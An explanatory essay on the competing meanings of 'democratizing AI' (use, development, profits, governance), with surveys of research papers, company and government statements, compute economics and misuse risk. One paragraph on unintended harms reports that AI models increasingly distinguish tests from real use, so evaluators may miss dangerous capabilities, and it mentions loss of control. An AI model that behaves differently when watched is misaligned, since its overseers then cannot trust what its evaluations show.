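# Competing meanings of "democratizing AI" and what each implies for risk

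## What are the four things "democratizing AI" can mean?

"Democratizing AI" can refer to four different aims: letting more people use artificial intelligence (AI), letting more people build it, sharing the money it earns, and giving the public a say in how companies and governments develop and regulate it. Technology companies, governments, academics and civil society groups all use the phrase, often without saying which aim they mean. The aims can conflict. For example, the public might choose to restrict some AI systems, and fewer people could then use or modify them.

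### Two older senses of the word

"Democratize" had two senses before anyone applied it to AI. In politics, to democratize a country or an institution is to move power from a ruler or a small group to the people who live under its decisions. In technology, it means making something widely available that used to be expensive or difficult. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 3D printers, which became much easier for the general public to buy, build and operate in the early 2010s. Commentators called this the democratization of 3D printing, although buying a printer gave people no influence over its manufacturer or the rules on what they may print.

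AI researchers mostly use the word in the technological sense. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, searched papers from leading machine learning and language technology conferences, published before late November 2023, for words containing "democra". They found 916 relevant passages in 506 papers and labelled each passage by theme and by the values it linked to democracy. The 213 papers that spoke of democratizing something overwhelmingly tied the word to access, ease of use and lower cost. Papers that mentioned democracy in other contexts tied it to decision-making, deliberation and debate. Of the 213 papers, 59% didn't explain how the democratization would happen and 75% gave no goal for it. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that "democratization" is a misnomer for "access" in this literature. Their sample includes only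 academic papers, so it is good evidence of how researchers use the word but weak evidence of what companies or ministers mean by it.

### Use, development, profits and governance

Seger and her co-authors, Aviv Ovadya, Ben Garfinkel, Divya Siddarth and Allan Dafoe, looked mainly at how AI companies use the term "democratizing AI" and found four meanings.

Democratization of use means making it easier or cheaper for more people to use existing AI systems. The main goal is to spread the benefits of using them, such as saved time, entertainment, or medical advice for people who live far from a doctor. For example, someone with a poor grasp of the local language can get a chatbot to draft a complaint to their landlord. Developers typically pursue this goal by combining a low price with an interface that people can use without training. They benefit too, because a large and varied public finds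 faults and abuses that internal testing missed.

Seger and colleagues point out that those benefits can also be spread without wide use. Pharmaceutical researchers could run a drug-discovery model under controlled conditions, and the resulting medicines could go to anyone who needed them. The distinction between spreading use and spreading benefits matters for such a model because few people outside the industry would gain much from running it, and a malicious user could use it to search for new toxins.

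Democratization of development means enabling more people to train, modify, study or help design AI systems. Its advocates hope mainly for faster innovation and for products that suit people who are unlike the staff of a few large laboratories. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, the philosopher Ting-an Lin illustrates the second hope with a health-tracking app that Apple advertised as comprehensive but that could not track a menstrual cycle. Lin argues that a more varied design team would probably have caught the omission. Advocates also expect outside developers to find flaws that a laboratory's own staff overlook. The typical method is to share a finished model so that others can adapt it, as when a hospital trains an existing model further on its own X-ray images. In a more ambitious project, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works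 in 46 languages, over the course of a year, with coordination from the start-up Hugging Face and money from the French government.

Lin divides this meaning further. Some measures lower technical barriers, for example by sharing models and datasets or offering tools that need no programming. Another approach, participatory design, involves people who may never work with the code. A patient can take part in development without any computing power by helping decide what a diagnostic tool should look for.

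Democratization of profits means distributing more widely the money earned by those who build and control AI. It aims to keep AI from widening the gap between rich and poor, within and between countries, and to ease the burden on people who lose work to automation. The obvious method is to tax the profits and spend the revenue publicly, and alternatives include philanthropy and advance pledges by companies. If a state taxed AI companies and paid every resident a monthly sum from the proceeds, a translator who no longer received commissions would get a share of AI's profits without ever using an AI system.

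Democratizing AI governance means giving affected people influence over decisions about how AI is built, released, used and regulated. One goal is for these decisions to reflect the will of the people who live with the results. Another is legitimacy, which a decision has when the way it was made gives those affected reason to accept it, even if they think it is wrong. Methods include ordinary legislation and citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of residents, chosen by lot, hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. For example, a town could ask such an assembly to consider police use of facial recognition.

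### Access and money against decisions

A person who has access to a model or receives money can decide alone how to use it, but a share in a decision can only be exercised with others, and the result binds those who voted against it. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*, a shorter post on the same taxonomy, Seger compares AI governance with speed limits, restrictions on firearm ownership and controls on medicines, all of which democracies adopt and all of which reduce what individuals may do. Making AI governance more democratic may therefore reduce access to AI.

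The same post describes a case in which access grew without a change in governance. Stability AI, a British company, allowed anyone who accepted its terms to download and modify Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Far more people could then take part in development. But one company had made the decision for everybody, even though the model can produce damaging fake pictures of real people as well as art.

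Other critics focus on ownership. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), "democratization" in the AI business means broad access to usage, which companies lease to their customers while keeping control of the system. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) similarly warns that public access does not guarantee a redistribution of power. Access can still be valuable, since a cheap and reliable translation service helps its users whoever owns it. But these objections do mean that we can't infer how many people control an AI system from how many use it.

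Seger and colleagues hold that governance takes precedence over the other meanings, and they suggest plainer words, such as "broad accessibility", for speakers who only mean making AI available to everyone. Lin would keep the label for use, development and governance, as long as speakers say which they mean. Lin worries about "democracy washing", in which a flattering and very general label shields a company's practices from scrutiny. The two remedies are similar in practice, because both require speakers to say what they want to spread. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a study of collective control over AI, specifies that its subject is the democratization of governance.

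### Profits or benefits, four meanings or three

Seger's shorter post uses "benefits" where the longer paper uses "profits", and its definition is broader. The paper covers the value that accrues to organisations that build and control advanced AI, while the post covers the benefits that accrue to communities that build, control *and adopt* it. An insurance company that buys an AI service and halves its cost of handling claims neither builds nor controls the AI, so its savings count only under the post's definition. A tax based on the paper's definition would fall on a handful of AI developers, whereas one based on the post's could reach much of the economy.

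"Benefits" also include things other than money, such as better health and saved time. People mostly obtain these by using AI, so the broader word makes this meaning overlap with the democratization of use. "Profits" keeps the two meanings separate but leaves out the adopters. Seger concedes in the post that discussion tends to centre on profits, and *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (Seger, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, uses that word again.

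Lin works with three meanings of democratizing AI, covering its use, development and governance, and leaves out profits. Lin knows the fourfold division but selects the meanings that seem most notable for asking whether democratizing AI would reduce algorithmic injustice. By this Lin means the way AI, together with existing laws, habits and inequalities, places undeserved burdens on some social groups and gives unearned advantages to others. Lin distinguishes the three meanings by treating AI as a tool when the topic is use, as a field of innovation when the topic is development, and as something to regulate when the topic is governance, but never as a source of income. That omission matters to anyone interested in power, since people can have cheap access to AI, opportunities to build it and a vote on its regulation while nearly all the revenue still goes to a few firms.

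### Models, weights and compute

Each of the four aims requires something different of the technology behind AI. A current AI model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. The weights largely determine what the model produces in response to a given input.

Training sets the model's weights. The model receives an example, such as a stretch of text, and produces an output. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how changing each weight would alter the error in that output, and the software shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes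 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to suit it to a particular task. It can be much cheaper than the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 1,000 examples generated by a state-of-the-art model were enough to fine-tune another highly capable model. Inference is running a trained model to get answers, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

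All of this uses compute, the processing power on which AI runs, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Public compute is compute that a government or public body owns, funds or subsidises for others to use. The size of a computing job is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as one indication that a model able to generate language, images or video from text counts as "general-purpose" under EU law. A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need a little over three years to do that much arithmetic. A thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need about 28 hours.

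Inference is small by comparison for any one user and enormous in total. The dominant operation in AI arithmetic, as *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) explains, multiplies two numbers and adds a third (*a* × *b* + *c*), which makes two FLOP. A typical language model performs roughly one such operation per weight for every token, a word or piece of a word, that it processes, although some designs use only part of their weights each time. This gives a rule of thumb:

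inference FLOP ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 10 billion weights would use about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens. If its training took 10²³ FLOP, then 5 billion answers of that length would use as much compute as the training did. If 500 million people each asked for one answer a day, that would take ten days. These figures are illustrative, but they show why inference can use far more total compute than training once a model serves hundreds of millions of people. Models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer use even more compute for inference.

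A large training run is a single job that must occupy many connected chips for a long time, which few organisations can pay for, whereas inference divides into many small jobs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that inference has been getting cheaper while the compute for advanced training continues to concentrate. Access to AI can therefore become cheaper while fewer organisations are able to build the most powerful models.

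People reach a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The provider can monitor requests, refuse them or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. "Open source" is a stricter term that usually also requires releasing code, training data and documentation, though experts disagree about exactly which parts.

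An open-weight model may be free to download, but a large one will not run on an ordinary laptop. Smaller ones increasingly will. Compressed versions of the Qwen3.5 open-weight models, from February 2026, circulated for use on people's own machines. Open weights therefore widen both use and development, but how much depends on the hardware people have. In her 2024 article, Seger cautions against equating open release with democratization, since it is one of several ways to widen development, which is itself only one of the term's four meanings.

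### Misuse, concentration and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Three kinds of risk are relevant to the case for democratizing AI.

Misuse risk is the danger that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Fraud and fake intimate images are common examples, while cyberattacks and help with biological weapons are more serious ones. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The risk depends partly on how many people can reach a dangerous capability and what obstacles they face. Limits on compute can hinder a malicious group that wants to train a powerful model from scratch, but they do much less against a group that modifies an existing model. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the modifications with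 the greatest safety risks require negligible compute.

Concentration risk is the danger that a few companies, states or people gain unchecked power through control of AI. Seger and colleagues worry that individual companies decide for themselves which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable, under competitive pressure to decide fast. They compare this to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to BP's cost-cutting decisions. The comparison fits one part of the danger, a careless decision by a single powerful actor, but it fits less well when such an actor competently uses AI to dominate others.

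The third kind covers harms that nobody intended, from accidents to loss of control. In mild cases, AI systems invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, increase the risk because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. In the extreme case, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. They added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

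A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can deny access to a would-be attacker, but also to a competitor or a critic. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer deny access to any of them.

| Meaning | What spreads | To whom | What the compute is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Access to existing AI systems | Anyone who wants help or services from AI | Inference, in very many small jobs |
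| Development | The means to train, modify, study or help design AI | Researchers, smaller firms, public bodies, hobbyists and the people a system should serve | Training, fine-tuning and testing; little or none for participatory design |
| Profits | Money earned by those who build and control AI | Residents, displaced workers, countries without leading AI firms | Nothing on the recipients' side; it helps to earn the money |
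| Governance | Influence over decisions about AI | The people whom those decisions affect | Little for deliberation, some for independent tests; its allocation is itself a matter to decide |

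## Who calls for democratizing AI, and which meaning do they intend?

Academic researchers who write about "democratizing AI" usually mean making it cheaper or easier to use or build. Companies and governments use the phrase more loosely, often combining two or three of its four meanings in one statement. The evidence is stronger for researchers because two teams have systematically surveyed academic papers. For companies and governments, the evidence is individual posts and declarations, each of which shows only what one speaker promised.

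### Papers by AI researchers

Subramonian and colleagues drew their sample from the ACL Anthology, an online library of research on language technology, and from three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They extracted 4,203 sentences containing "democra" and discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that only named an organisation or quoted a tweet. This left 916 passages, which they analysed.

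Two of the authors labelled 300 passages separately, agreed on common categories and then labelled the rest. "Democratization" was by far the most frequent theme, appearing in 213 papers. Another 67 papers described something as good for democracy, such as debate, and 58 described a danger to it, such as misinformation. In 35 papers, the text treated democracy as a mathematical idea, as when several programs vote on how to classify a word.

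The two authors agreed almost perfectly on explicit themes, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.973 out of a maximum of 1. For finer labels, such as "consensus" or "equality", kappa was only 0.349. They consider this respectable with 110 possible labels, but kappa already allows for chance, so their findings about values are less certain than their findings about themes.

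Few of the papers engaged with research on democracy. Most (76.1%) of those that used a "democra" word used it only once, typically in the abstract, introduction or conclusion. A total of 181 papers cited nothing from outside computer science, mathematics and linguistics, and another 88 cited only one such work. Subramonian and colleagues also read 30 of the "democratization" papers in full, and none of these papers considered what exactly was being democratized or set out a plan for doing it.

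When researchers explained how democratization would happen, they often pointed to savings in compute, time or money. On this view, a method that halves the compute needed to train a model democratizes AI. But the largest laboratories can use the same method, and may use the savings to train a bigger model. Researchers most often gave access and use without expertise as goals, while shared profits and public decision-making were not among the common ones. A single author coded these causes and goals, and nobody checked the figures for missing explanations, although the team did check the themes.

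### Papers about medical AI

Public decision-making features more prominently in medicine. In *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022) searched for English-language writing on AI and democratization and got 2,071 results. They removed duplicates, kept the articles that discussed the subject in detail, and added documents from professional and international bodies, for a total of 35 texts. For each, they asked what its authors wanted to democratize, who the "demos" (the people) was, and what theory of democracy the proposal was based on. They found four clusters.

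| What the texts want to democratize | Who the "people" are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, with AI as the means | Patients, especially those with poor access to care | Software that assesses a child's face for signs of genetic syndromes where specialists are scarce |
| The making and use of medical AI | Doctors and biomedical researchers who cannot program | A virtual-reality platform where users train a model by grabbing and sorting images |
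| Health data | Professionals who need the data and patients whom the data describe | Training one model on data that stay at several hospitals |
| Decisions about medical AI | Everyone whom medical AI affects | Binding laws, or patients' involvement in design |

The difference between the two surveys is probably partly due to their methods. Subramonian and colleagues included papers that used the word in passing, while Rubeis and colleagues selected texts that discussed democratization at length, and people who do that are more likely to consider who makes decisions. Rubeis and colleagues did not count the texts in each cluster, so their study shows the range of meanings in medicine but not how common each one is. None of the clusters is about sharing profits.

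They are most critical of the first cluster, especially the physician Eric Topol, who expects patients to gain power over paternalistic doctors by owning their health data. In their view, this treats patients as consumers and reduces democracy to freedom from interference. A patient who owns a file of heart readings still cannot process data on the scale that a large technology company can, and has no say over which tools the company builds. They also cite two other critics, Morley and Floridi, who say there is no clear evidence that mobile health technology strengthens patients' autonomy.

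### Company statements from 2016 to 2022

Technology companies adopted the phrase well before the current generation of chatbots. Seger and colleagues quote a 2016 article in which Microsoft promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all", mainly by building it into every application. This is democratization of use, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in it because it sold the applications.

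In a 2021 talk, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that employees of technology companies cannot imagine all the valuable things AI could do, so "hundreds of millions or billions of people" should be able to harness it. Seger and colleagues classify this as democratization of development, although many of those people might only use finished products. Later in the talk, Scott called for "real democratisation" and said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American west coast. This is clearly the profits meaning, and it is unusual for an executive at one of the companies that stood to gain to call for it. But Scott did not say how to achieve this goal, and stating it does not commit Microsoft to anything.

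In May 2022, Meta shared OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (numbers set by training). Meta put the words "democratizing access to large-scale language models" in the announcement's web address, but in the headline it offered the model to "the broader AI research community". The release widened participation in AI development only among specialists, who could now study a kind of model whose internals they had mostly been unable to examine.

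Stability AI used several meanings in the same year. In its launch announcement for Stable Diffusion, the company promised to empower "billions of people" to make art within seconds, which is about wider use. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, also made a case for wider development, arguing that people everywhere should build AI for themselves because only the Vietnamese know what is best for Vietnam. On another occasion, he defended the company's decision to release its model by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. That sounds like a demand for democratic governance, but Seger and colleagues point out that he wasn't discussing who should make such decisions.

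### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now includes governance in its definition of democratizing AI. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), lists democratization as the first of five principles and defines it as resisting AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". This would require that everyone have access to AI and that "key decisions about AI" be made by democratic processes and on egalitarian principles, "not just" by AI laboratories.

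This is more demanding than Microsoft's 2016 promise, since Altman acknowledges that access alone isn't enough. However, he doesn't specify which decisions are "key", which processes would count as democratic, or which public should take part, even though releasing a powerful model could affect people in every country. "Not just" also leaves room for laboratories to keep a large share of the decisions, and a company could satisfy the wording by consulting a citizens' assembly and then overruling it.

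Altman discusses money under a separate principle, "universal prosperity". He writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can participate in the value that AI creates. This is close to the democratization of profits, but Altman leaves the task to governments and doesn't promise a share of OpenAI's own revenue. Under the same principle, he calls for giving everyone easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute. He uses this goal to justify OpenAI's very large purchases of compute, which he admits look "weird" next to its revenue. People would have more compute to use, but they would get it through OpenAI's products, so OpenAI would still control it.

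Altman's fifth principle, "adaptability", anticipates a conflict between access and safety. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to limit its users' freedom to make society more resilient. If a model could help someone create a new pathogen, for example, OpenAI might restrict its use. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he doesn't promise the public a vote, even though restricting access to a powerful technology would surely be a "key decision" in the sense of his first principle.

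According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman contrasts control by a few companies with AI in the hands of many people, but doesn't consider the alternative of many competing providers. With this framing, OpenAI can present itself as a force for decentralization even if it supplies most of the AI. The article also questions how democratic processes would work in practice while AI labs spend millions on political lobbying.

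OpenAI's *public policy agenda* repeats the promise to resist concentrated power, but its list of principles omits the sentence about democratic processes. The agenda shortens the other four principles in the same way, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind. Still, a legislator who reads only the list would not learn that OpenAI has endorsed public decisions about AI.

### The New Delhi Declaration

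Governments tend to speak of democratizing AI among countries. The largest such statement is the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, the fourth in a series of international AI summits and the first in the Global South. Its endorsers include 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

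In its three-sentence section on "Democratizing AI Resources", the signatories describe digital infrastructure and affordable internet connections as prerequisites for using AI. They then recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". Finally, they "take note of" a document called the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. It is a voluntary framework, with no legal force, for widening access to basic AI resources, encouraging innovation that suits local needs and strengthening "resilient AI ecosystems" within each country's laws.

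"Develop" corresponds to the democratization of development, and "adopt and deploy" to the democratization of use. Both are for countries, and citizens appear only as beneficiaries. If a government bought thousands of chips and reserved them for its ministries and one favoured company, the country would be better able to develop AI, but most residents would have no more access than before. The passage also doesn't define "AI resources". The word "compute" does not appear in the declaration, although a country needs compute to train a large model or run one for its population.

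The declaration contains little about profits. The preamble calls for humanity to share AI's benefits, and another section describes the economic growth expected from wide adoption. Neither includes a tax, fund or other way to move money from the companies and countries that earn it. Faster growth in an adopting country might raise incomes there, but part of the country's spending on AI would still go to foreign suppliers.

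On decisions, the signatories promise to respect national sovereignty and work with many kinds of stakeholders, but they give residents no particular role in choosing which AI systems their governments adopt. This helps explain how Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, could endorse a text that takes note of "democratic diffusion".

The word "risk" does not appear in the declaration. In a section on secure and trusted AI, the signatories call security important, refer to voluntary measures led by industry, and favour policies that enable innovation and promote the public interest. They do not discuss whether wider access might help criminals, or how to handle AI that escapes human control. They also do not mention the concentration of AI resources, although the organisers had made it central to the case for the summit. In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins*,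 the organisers warned that these resources were "concentrated among select nations and corporations" and that this limited AI suited to local languages and cultures.

The vagueness probably made agreement easier. The United States and Britain had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at the previous summit, in Paris, but both endorsed this one. The Charter has less force than its prominence at the summit might imply. Harvard's Ash Center says the declaration's signatories endorsed it, but the declaration only has them "take note of" it, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without adopting it.

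"Diffusion" is ambiguous, like "democratization". The Ash Center asks whether it means the number of people with AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs who build on them, or the share of the economy that uses AI. A country could do well on the last measure if a few large banks and factories automated their work. Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of India's national AI programme, co-wrote an article about "democratic diffusion". The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* summarises the idea as a shift away from the concentration of resources and towards the spread of AI capabilities. This is a call for wider access, but it doesn't settle who within a country should receive or control those capabilities.

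Some critics wanted the summit to adopt the meanings of democratization that its declaration neglects. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, welcome the declaration's support for open-source AI but find no concrete commitments behind it. They contrast the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as the US-India agreement and the EU's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, which impose obligations that favour large technology companies. Shared software and data, they argue, become a true commons only if value flows back to the communities that produce them and those communities have a say in how the technology develops. They want to democratize both profits and governance because they fear that volunteers and poorer countries will otherwise supply free material for other people's products.

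An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, argued before the summit that India already had suitable methods for public control of AI. The country's right-to-information law lets citizens scrutinise the state, and "social audits" let them check how public programmes operate. A social audit of AI might let villagers examine how a welfare office's software had classified them, which would give them influence over a system they neither own nor operate.

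### Xi Jinping's offer to BRICS

Seven months later, China's president, Xi Jinping, made a more specific offer. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, he proposed an open-source AI community for the group's eleven emerging economies, which include China, India, Brazil and Russia. According to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026), China would lead the community, and members would work together to build and apply large language models and would receive seminars and training courses. Xi also proposed a shared cloud platform, which Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, says is meant for digital-skills training, technology exchanges and closer links between industries.

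Like the February declaration, this offer would help countries use and develop AI, but it also names things they would receive. The models discussed in The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* include DeepSeek and Qwen, which developers can download and run on their own infrastructure, subject to the licence. A BRICS government that ran such a model itself would not depend on an American company's willingness to keep serving it. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models appeal to developing countries partly because they are often cheaper than American ones.

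Downloading a model doesn't provide the hardware to run it. According to Fortune, the Chinese company Moonshot described its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A country with few data centres would have to rent computers from others or settle for a smaller model. The reported offer includes models, training and a platform for cooperation, but not chips.

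Xi also discussed governance in his speech. 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага зона за изкуствен интелект с отворен код*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on news agencies, quotes him as saying that all states should write international rules, and he called for a consensus-based global framework for AI. According to Raj, he also urged countries to treat one another as equals whatever their size or wealth and to stay out of one another's internal affairs. This would democratize governance between states, since Ethiopia would have the same formal standing as China. But non-interference would leave each government free to decide whether its own people had any influence. A government can therefore demand equality between states even if its own citizens cannot vote it out.

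The other members did not adopt Xi's plan. The summit's joint New Delhi Declaration commits members more broadly to cooperating on access to AI resources while keeping AI safe, secure and reliable. According to ABP Live's *China's Open-Source AI Push Meets India's Call For Inclusive Technology At BRICS*, the declaration also names deepfakes, misinformation and cybercrime as risks, so it is more explicit about misuse than the February declaration. ETV Bharat interprets the omission of Xi's plan as a sign that members such as India and the United Arab Emirates have not fully accepted China's vision. India is spending public money on its own infrastructure and models, so it has reason to want access without Chinese leadership. The Indian Express notes that China will chair BRICS in 2027 and could then put the plan forward again.

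### "Democratic AI" as AI led by democracies

"Democratic AI" can also mean AI whose development is led by democratic states. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) traces this use to a newspaper article that Altman published in 2024. Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen and extend their own power. "Democratic" here describes the political system of the leading countries, so the term could apply even if three American companies built all the AI, kept the profits and did not consult the public.

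This meaning can support restricting chip exports. Advanced AI may bring military and economic power. If democracies limit sales of advanced chips to authoritarian rivals, the rivals should train fewer powerful models, or train them later, and the democracies should stay ahead. Stan reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wants tighter controls on chip exports. According to The Indian Express, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used similar reasoning to argue that China could close or reverse the gap if American companies alone slowed AI development, so a lasting global slowdown would need some agreement with China.

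Someone who wants to prevent concentrated power could reasonably accept this argument. Chips sent to an authoritarian state may end up with its security services and could make surveillance cheaper without giving ordinary residents any useful access. The argument is less convincing as a claim about democracy in general. A US lead doesn't ensure that Americans have influence over AI companies, and it gives people in other countries none. Chip controls may also fail to preserve the lead. Fortune reports that some analysts now see China as innovating in AI rather than just catching up. This doesn't prove that controls are useless, because Chinese companies might have advanced faster with more chips.

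Suppose a public university in an authoritarian country wants to buy 10,000 advanced chips. An advocate of wider use or development has a reason to approve the sale, since students and researchers could run and train models they cannot afford now. So does someone concerned with profits, if the chips would help local firms earn money that would otherwise go abroad. A supporter of "democratic AI" in the geopolitical sense has a reason to refuse, because the chips could help a rival government catch up.

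Democratic governance doesn't require either answer. An elected legislature in the exporting country could openly debate the sale and ban it, and the ban would be democratically made even though it reduced access. But the ban would also affect the university's researchers, who could not vote for that legislature.

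## What happens to risk when more people can use AI?

Wider use of AI increases the risk of misuse, because some of the new users will want to do harm. How much depends on what the model can do and how well its provider can refuse dangerous requests. For an ordinary writing or translation tool, the benefits of wide use very probably outweigh the harm. That is much less clear for a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen.

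### How compute limits use

Compute matters to the democratization of use because generating each answer uses compute. A provider with more or cheaper compute can lower its prices, raise each customer's usage limit, or accept more customers.

The amount of compute a provider needs also depends on what its customers ask for. A model with 10 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token, so a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could produce at most 4.3 trillion tokens a day. That would be enough for 4.3 billion chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each, but only 4.3 million jobs for AI agents that use a million tokens each. A provider whose customers switch from chatbots to agents can therefore run short of compute even if it gains no new customers.

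Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them. According to *La era de la IA barata llegó a su fin*, a June 2026 article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users at the start of the year but 35 million paying subscribers. The article puts the cost of serving all users at about $17 billion a year, or roughly $20 per user. Free access on this scale lasts only as long as investors or other customers cover the cost.

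Providers can also ration use instead of raising prices. Google's paid Gemini Pro plan used to allow about 100 requests a day at the highest level of reasoning. In May 2026, Google replaced this with a limit that varies with the difficulty of the request, the length of the conversation and server load. Krytyka Polityczna's *Koniec baśni?*, a Polish article on the change, reports that Google keeps the formula secret and that one paying customer reached the limit after five requests.

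### Cheaper models and more expensive frontier models

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, while the cost of running the best available model has been rising. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a standard test by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. They then fitted an equation of this form:

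log(price of running the test) = *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × time

The coefficient *c* measures how price changes over time at constant performance. For the models that offered the best value between April 2024 and November 2025, the price fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. The central estimate was a 5.3-fold annual fall on a set of difficult science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and an 11.7-fold fall on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The software engineering data were sparse enough to be consistent with no fall at all. If the price fell fivefold a year, a task that costs $1 today would cost 4 cents in two years.

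Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms, which do the same task with less arithmetic, and the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Much of the fall therefore happened without anyone adding compute.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model performed best rose between three- and eighteenfold a year, an estimate based on only five to seven record-setting models per test. The cost rose because these models were larger and generated much more text while reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slight improvement in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the best performance becomes ten times as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, the best AI may become available mainly to people and organisations with large budgets.

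Newer studies don't settle whether completing a task with AI has become cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, but a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price of a completed task from April 2025 onwards, but its estimates don't show whether that price rose or fell. A major weakness is that the study applies token counts from July and August 2026 to all the earlier months. Hardware may also be pushing prices up. Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that between August and October 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserving Nvidia's H100, a chip first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour.

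### Rationed AI as a matter of social justice

The British journalist James O'Malley pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly runs out of tokens, after which ChatGPT refuses his requests for hours or even days. For $100 a month he could have five times as many tokens, but he would have to give up other things to afford it. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), he argues that this limit annoys him but could become a serious injustice for poorer people.

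O'Malley thinks the intelligence a person can apply to a task will increasingly be the sum of their own brain and the AI compute they can pay for. He imagines agents that manage people's money or negotiate with the government over their benefits. If richer people can buy more of this help, they will get more done, widening the gap between them and everyone else. He makes this argument conditional on AI proving as useful as its most optimistic supporters predict and on compute staying scarce and expensive.

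Falling prices weaken his argument where people only need a fixed standard of help. A model that can translate a doctor's letter well enough today will probably cost very little to use in a few years. His argument is stronger where people compete. If a tenant with a free chatbot disputes a bill with a landlord who uses the best available agent, cheaper inference helps both of them and may leave the tenant as far behind as before. A personal allowance of compute would help the tenant only if it kept up with what landlords could buy.

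### Benefits of wider use

Many people have no expert to advise them, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Brody (2026), in *AI is McDonald's*, compares AI to fast food, which was worse than a good restaurant's food but let far more families eat out. He argues that advocates for poor and marginalised groups should take even a flawed tool seriously if it makes up for a lack of money, skills or time. This argument is persuasive for tasks where users can spot mistakes, such as organising files, but less so for legal or medical advice, where a confident wrong answer could cause someone to miss a deadline or delay treatment.

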